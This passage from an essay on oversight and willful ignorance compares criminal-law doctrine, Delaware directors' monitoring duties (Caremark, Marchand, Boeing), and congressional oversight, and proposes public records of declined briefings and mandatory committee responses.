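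Sarch rejects that approach. He argues that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge when a person who suspects wrongdoing culpably violates a duty to inform himself reasonably. His test is easier to apply to overseers, because we can often find out what a legislator had reason to suspect and what she could have read, but we can only guess what she would have done if she had read it. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance* he argues that some egregious reckless ignorance should also count as knowledge. That could cover a member who skipped one briefing after another without meaning to avoid learning anything.

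Some ignorance is justified. Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) defends certain lawyers and doctors who avoid learning whether their clients or patients are telling the truth, and argues that ignorance is culpable only when the decision to stay ignorant is unjustified. A legislator who leaves drug trials to a stricter regulator, as in Tai's model, would have a good defense on this view.

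Greenberg, in *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, suggests a simpler approach, that ignorance excuses conduct only if it explains it. If you run over your neighbor's dog because it was asleep under your car where you couldn't see it, your ignorance explains what happened. If you were too drunk to notice the dog, your drunkenness is the explanation, even though you didn't know the dog was there. By this standard Stennis has a poor excuse. He told Schlesinger to go ahead before hearing the details, so his ignorance doesn't explain why he failed to object.

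Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but wants courts to narrow it, or suspend it until research shows that they can apply it accurately and fairly. In one case he discusses, a woman said she first suspected that her car contained drugs while she was driving on a highway, where it was unsafe to stop and look. If courts have difficulty judging such a claim, voters will find it harder still to judge why a senator skipped a briefing.

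The criminal doctrine is also limited as a model for overseers because it applies to someone who avoids knowledge while doing something else wrong, such as transporting drugs. A legislator who fails to ask usually hasn't done anything else wrong. People whose job is to watch others are a better comparison.

### The directors' duty to stay informed

Company directors depend on managers for information much as legislators depend on agencies. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts have said since 1996 that directors must make an effort to stay informed. That year's case involved Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must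 try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for alerting them to problems.

In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court said plaintiffs must show either that the directors set up no reporting system at all, or that they set one up and consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases plaintiffs must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness isn't enough. Allen had called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and judges dismiss most of these claims before trial.

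*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim could survive. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. Managers had received reports of contamination, but nothing in the board's minutes indicated that directors had heard about them. The directors pointed out that the company had to follow food safety regulations and that managers briefed them on its operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough, because food safety was essential to a company that sold only ice cream. The directors could plausibly say they hadn't known about the contamination, but this didn't help them, because they were accused of never arranging to find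 out.

Before suing, the shareholder had used a legal right to inspect the company's records. The board's minutes did not mention food safety reports, so the court could infer that the board had not discussed them. A congressional committee's silence is consistent with all five explanations of the unread logs. A gap in a board's minutes is much better evidence, because boards have a duty to monitor and normally keep minutes.

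In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors to proceed, after two crashes of the 737 Max had killed 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Such settlements probably deter directors less than one might expect from the sums, although directors also want to avoid having a judge describe their failures in public.

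Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee in 2019, after the second crash but before the ruling, and the settlement required the board to add a director with relevant experience. But the committee had existed for more than four years when a panel blew out of a Boeing jet flown by Alaska Airlines in January 2024. Evidence about other companies is mostly indirect. After *Marchand*, law firms advised boards to discuss their most serious risks regularly and to record that they had done so, but better records don't show that directors learned more.

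A congressional committee would easily pass the first half of the Delaware test, since Congress has committees, briefings and notification laws. The second half would be harder to pass, because members of the intelligence committees who never come in to read the classified documents may be consciously failing to monitor.

### Why nobody can sue a senator

Legislators readily accuse companies of willful blindness. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, admitted to Congress that his company should have known that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained its users' data. Senator Richard Blumenthal called what had happened "in effect willful blindness". Shareholders later sued Facebook's leaders in Delaware over how they had overseen privacy, and the defendants settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial.

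Nobody could bring a comparable case against the senators who oversaw Facebook. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. The Supreme Court has extended this protection to votes, committee investigations and other legislative acts, and to aides who help with them. A court therefore can't hold a member liable for what she did or didn't ask at a hearing, though prosecutors can still charge her with taking a bribe, and people can sue her over a defamatory press release.

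Legislators have immunity for good reasons. Without it, a president could have his critics in Congress prosecuted, and a company could sue a senator for asking hostile questions. If courts could punish legislators for not asking, judges would have to decide which questions a legislature should have considered important. Removing the immunity could easily make legislators more timid in their oversight.

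Congress has a legal duty to oversee. Oleszek notes that a 1946 law required committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies and programs they are responsible for. But a committee that neglects this duty faces no legal penalty. Each chamber can discipline its members, and party leaders can often take away a committee seat, but they have little reason to punish a colleague for leaving a friendly administration alone.

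Voters are therefore the main remaining threat, and experiments suggest how they might react. *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews studies in which people judged someone whose decision had caused harm. They blamed the willfully ignorant more than the innocently ignorant, but less than those who knew. They also blamed the willfully ignorant less when the information had been hard to get.

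People who avoid information are therefore still judged less harshly than people who knowingly cause harm. In some studies, how much less seemed to depend on what participants thought the person would have done with the information. They thought a chief executive who had chosen not to learn about a product's dangers was more likely to have launched it anyway than one whose ignorance wasn't deliberate. When researchers told participants what the person would have done, it mattered less whether the ignorance was deliberate. Voters may be more lenient with legislators, since an overseer usually fails to prevent harm rather than causing it.

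### Recording what overseers turn down

Voters can apply these distinctions only if they know who declined what. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten legislators on a committee miss a scandal. Three had turned down a briefing about it, and the agency had hidden it from the other seven. Well-informed voters would impose a penalty of 9 on each of the three and 1 on each of the seven. If voters can't tell them apart, everyone pays the average:

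(3 × 9 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 3.4.

With a public record, the penalty for refusing to ask would rise to 9, above the 8.4 needed to persuade the weakest legislator in the earlier worked inequality. The penalty would fall for the seven whom the agency had deceived. Voters may never be as harsh as assumed here, but the record would still help because it distinguishes those who refused to ask from those who were deceived.

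Each entry could list the date, the subject, who offered the information, which members accepted it, and any reason the others gave for declining. A member relying on a forthcoming GAO report could say so at the time, when the claim would be more believable than after a scandal. Entries about secret programs would have to stay sealed, perhaps for several years, but a later inquiry could open them.

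The overseen party would try to exploit the record. An agency could offer dozens of empty briefings and then blame members for missing them, much as the White House answered questions about surveillance with a list of 35 briefings. An AI developer could offer its incident logs under a bland title such as "safety update". Members would therefore need to be able to note in the record what a briefing left out. Independent sources, such as inspectors general and outside evaluators, should also be able to record their own offers.

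The harder problem is that a legislator can privately ask an agency not to make an offer. The record would then be empty, and the agency might be happy to cooperate. Independent sources would be less likely to agree, which is the main reason to include them.

### Requiring an answer

A legislature could also require its committees to answer certain reports in public. American law already sets deadlines for the executive branch to answer some reports, including those from crash investigators. Committees have few similar duties. For example, if an inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days, but no committee has to reply.

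A committee that receives such a report could have 90 days to publish what it will do, or why it will do nothing. Members would then find it harder to claim later that they had never heard of the problem, and journalists and election opponents would have a dated document to quote. The committee would still be free to disagree with the inspector.

The House tried something similar in 2009, when it adopted rules that required its committees to hold regular hearings on waste, fraud and mismanagement, including at least one on the programs GAO considers at high risk. The rules included no penalty for a committee that ignored them, and courts would be very reluctant to enforce them because the Constitution lets each chamber control its own procedures. A deadline is more likely to work if somebody outside the committee, such as GAO, publishes a list of overdue answers.

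### What happened when an inquiry blamed Congress

Legislators usually investigate other people's failures, but the law that created the 9/11 Commission included congressional oversight among the commission's subjects. In their July 2004 report, its ten members, five from each party, called Congress's oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism "dysfunctional" and warned that improving it would be among their most difficult and important recommendations.

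They were right about the difficulty. Congress reorganized the executive branch before the end of the year, creating a director of national intelligence to coordinate 15 agencies. It changed itself much less. The Senate dropped its intelligence committee's term limits, gave that committee a subcommittee on oversight, and added homeland security to another committee's name. It also created an appropriations subcommittee for intelligence, which had still never met when Zegart wrote seven years later.

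The House made its temporary homeland security committee permanent in 2005. Two years later it set up a panel, which included some intelligence committee members, to advise on intelligence spending. The panel's recommendations weren't binding, and the House dropped it after four years. Proposals to give the Senate's intelligence committee real control over spending failed three times.

After their official work ended, the commissioners opened a small, privately funded office to campaign for their recommendations. In December 2005 they gave Congress a D for its reform of intelligence oversight. In 2007 Lee Hamilton, the commission's former vice chairman, told the Senate's intelligence committee that Congress was not doing its job and that "the country is not as safe as it ought to be". Zegart reports that members of both parties nodded vigorously, but Hamilton's warning made no headlines and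 led to no major changes.

This is discouraging, because few inquiries will ever have more public attention or bipartisan support. But the commission mostly criticized how Congress was organized. A senator could agree that oversight was dysfunctional without admitting that she had done anything wrong, and could blame the appropriators for blocking the remedy. She would have found it much harder to agree with a finding that she had turned down a particular briefing in the summer of 2001.

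The commission had no complete record of refused information on which to base such findings. If committees kept one, future inquiries would be more threatening, but they would probably still have little effect on a legislator who expects to retire before any report comes out.

### The danger of box-ticking

The main objection to all these penalties is that people will do only what is needed to avoid them, so overseers could look more active while learning less. A director can sit through a safety presentation without listening, and a committee can meet a hearing requirement by choosing a harmless subject. Members who fear blame may also demand every document an agency has, which would give their few aides more than they could read.

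I think the objection is correct but less damaging than it seems, because even someone who attends reluctantly can no longer claim ignorance. If Stennis had let Schlesinger finish, he could not have said that he didn't know about the operation, even though he hadn't wanted to hear about it. If the operation had gone wrong, he would have had to explain why he let it continue.

This reply works only if the briefing is informative. A legislator who has to attend may prefer a vague one, and an agency with something to hide will provide it. Delaware's judges can at least look past formal compliance, as they did when Blue Bell's directors relied on general reports from managers. To do the same, Congress would need an inquiry or an auditor to compare what members were told with what the agency knew.

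The penalty should also be narrow. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to discover problems, not to discover every one. A legislature could similarly blame members only for refusing specific offers of information without a good reason. A member could then avoid blame by reading the file she was offered, without having to demand all the others.
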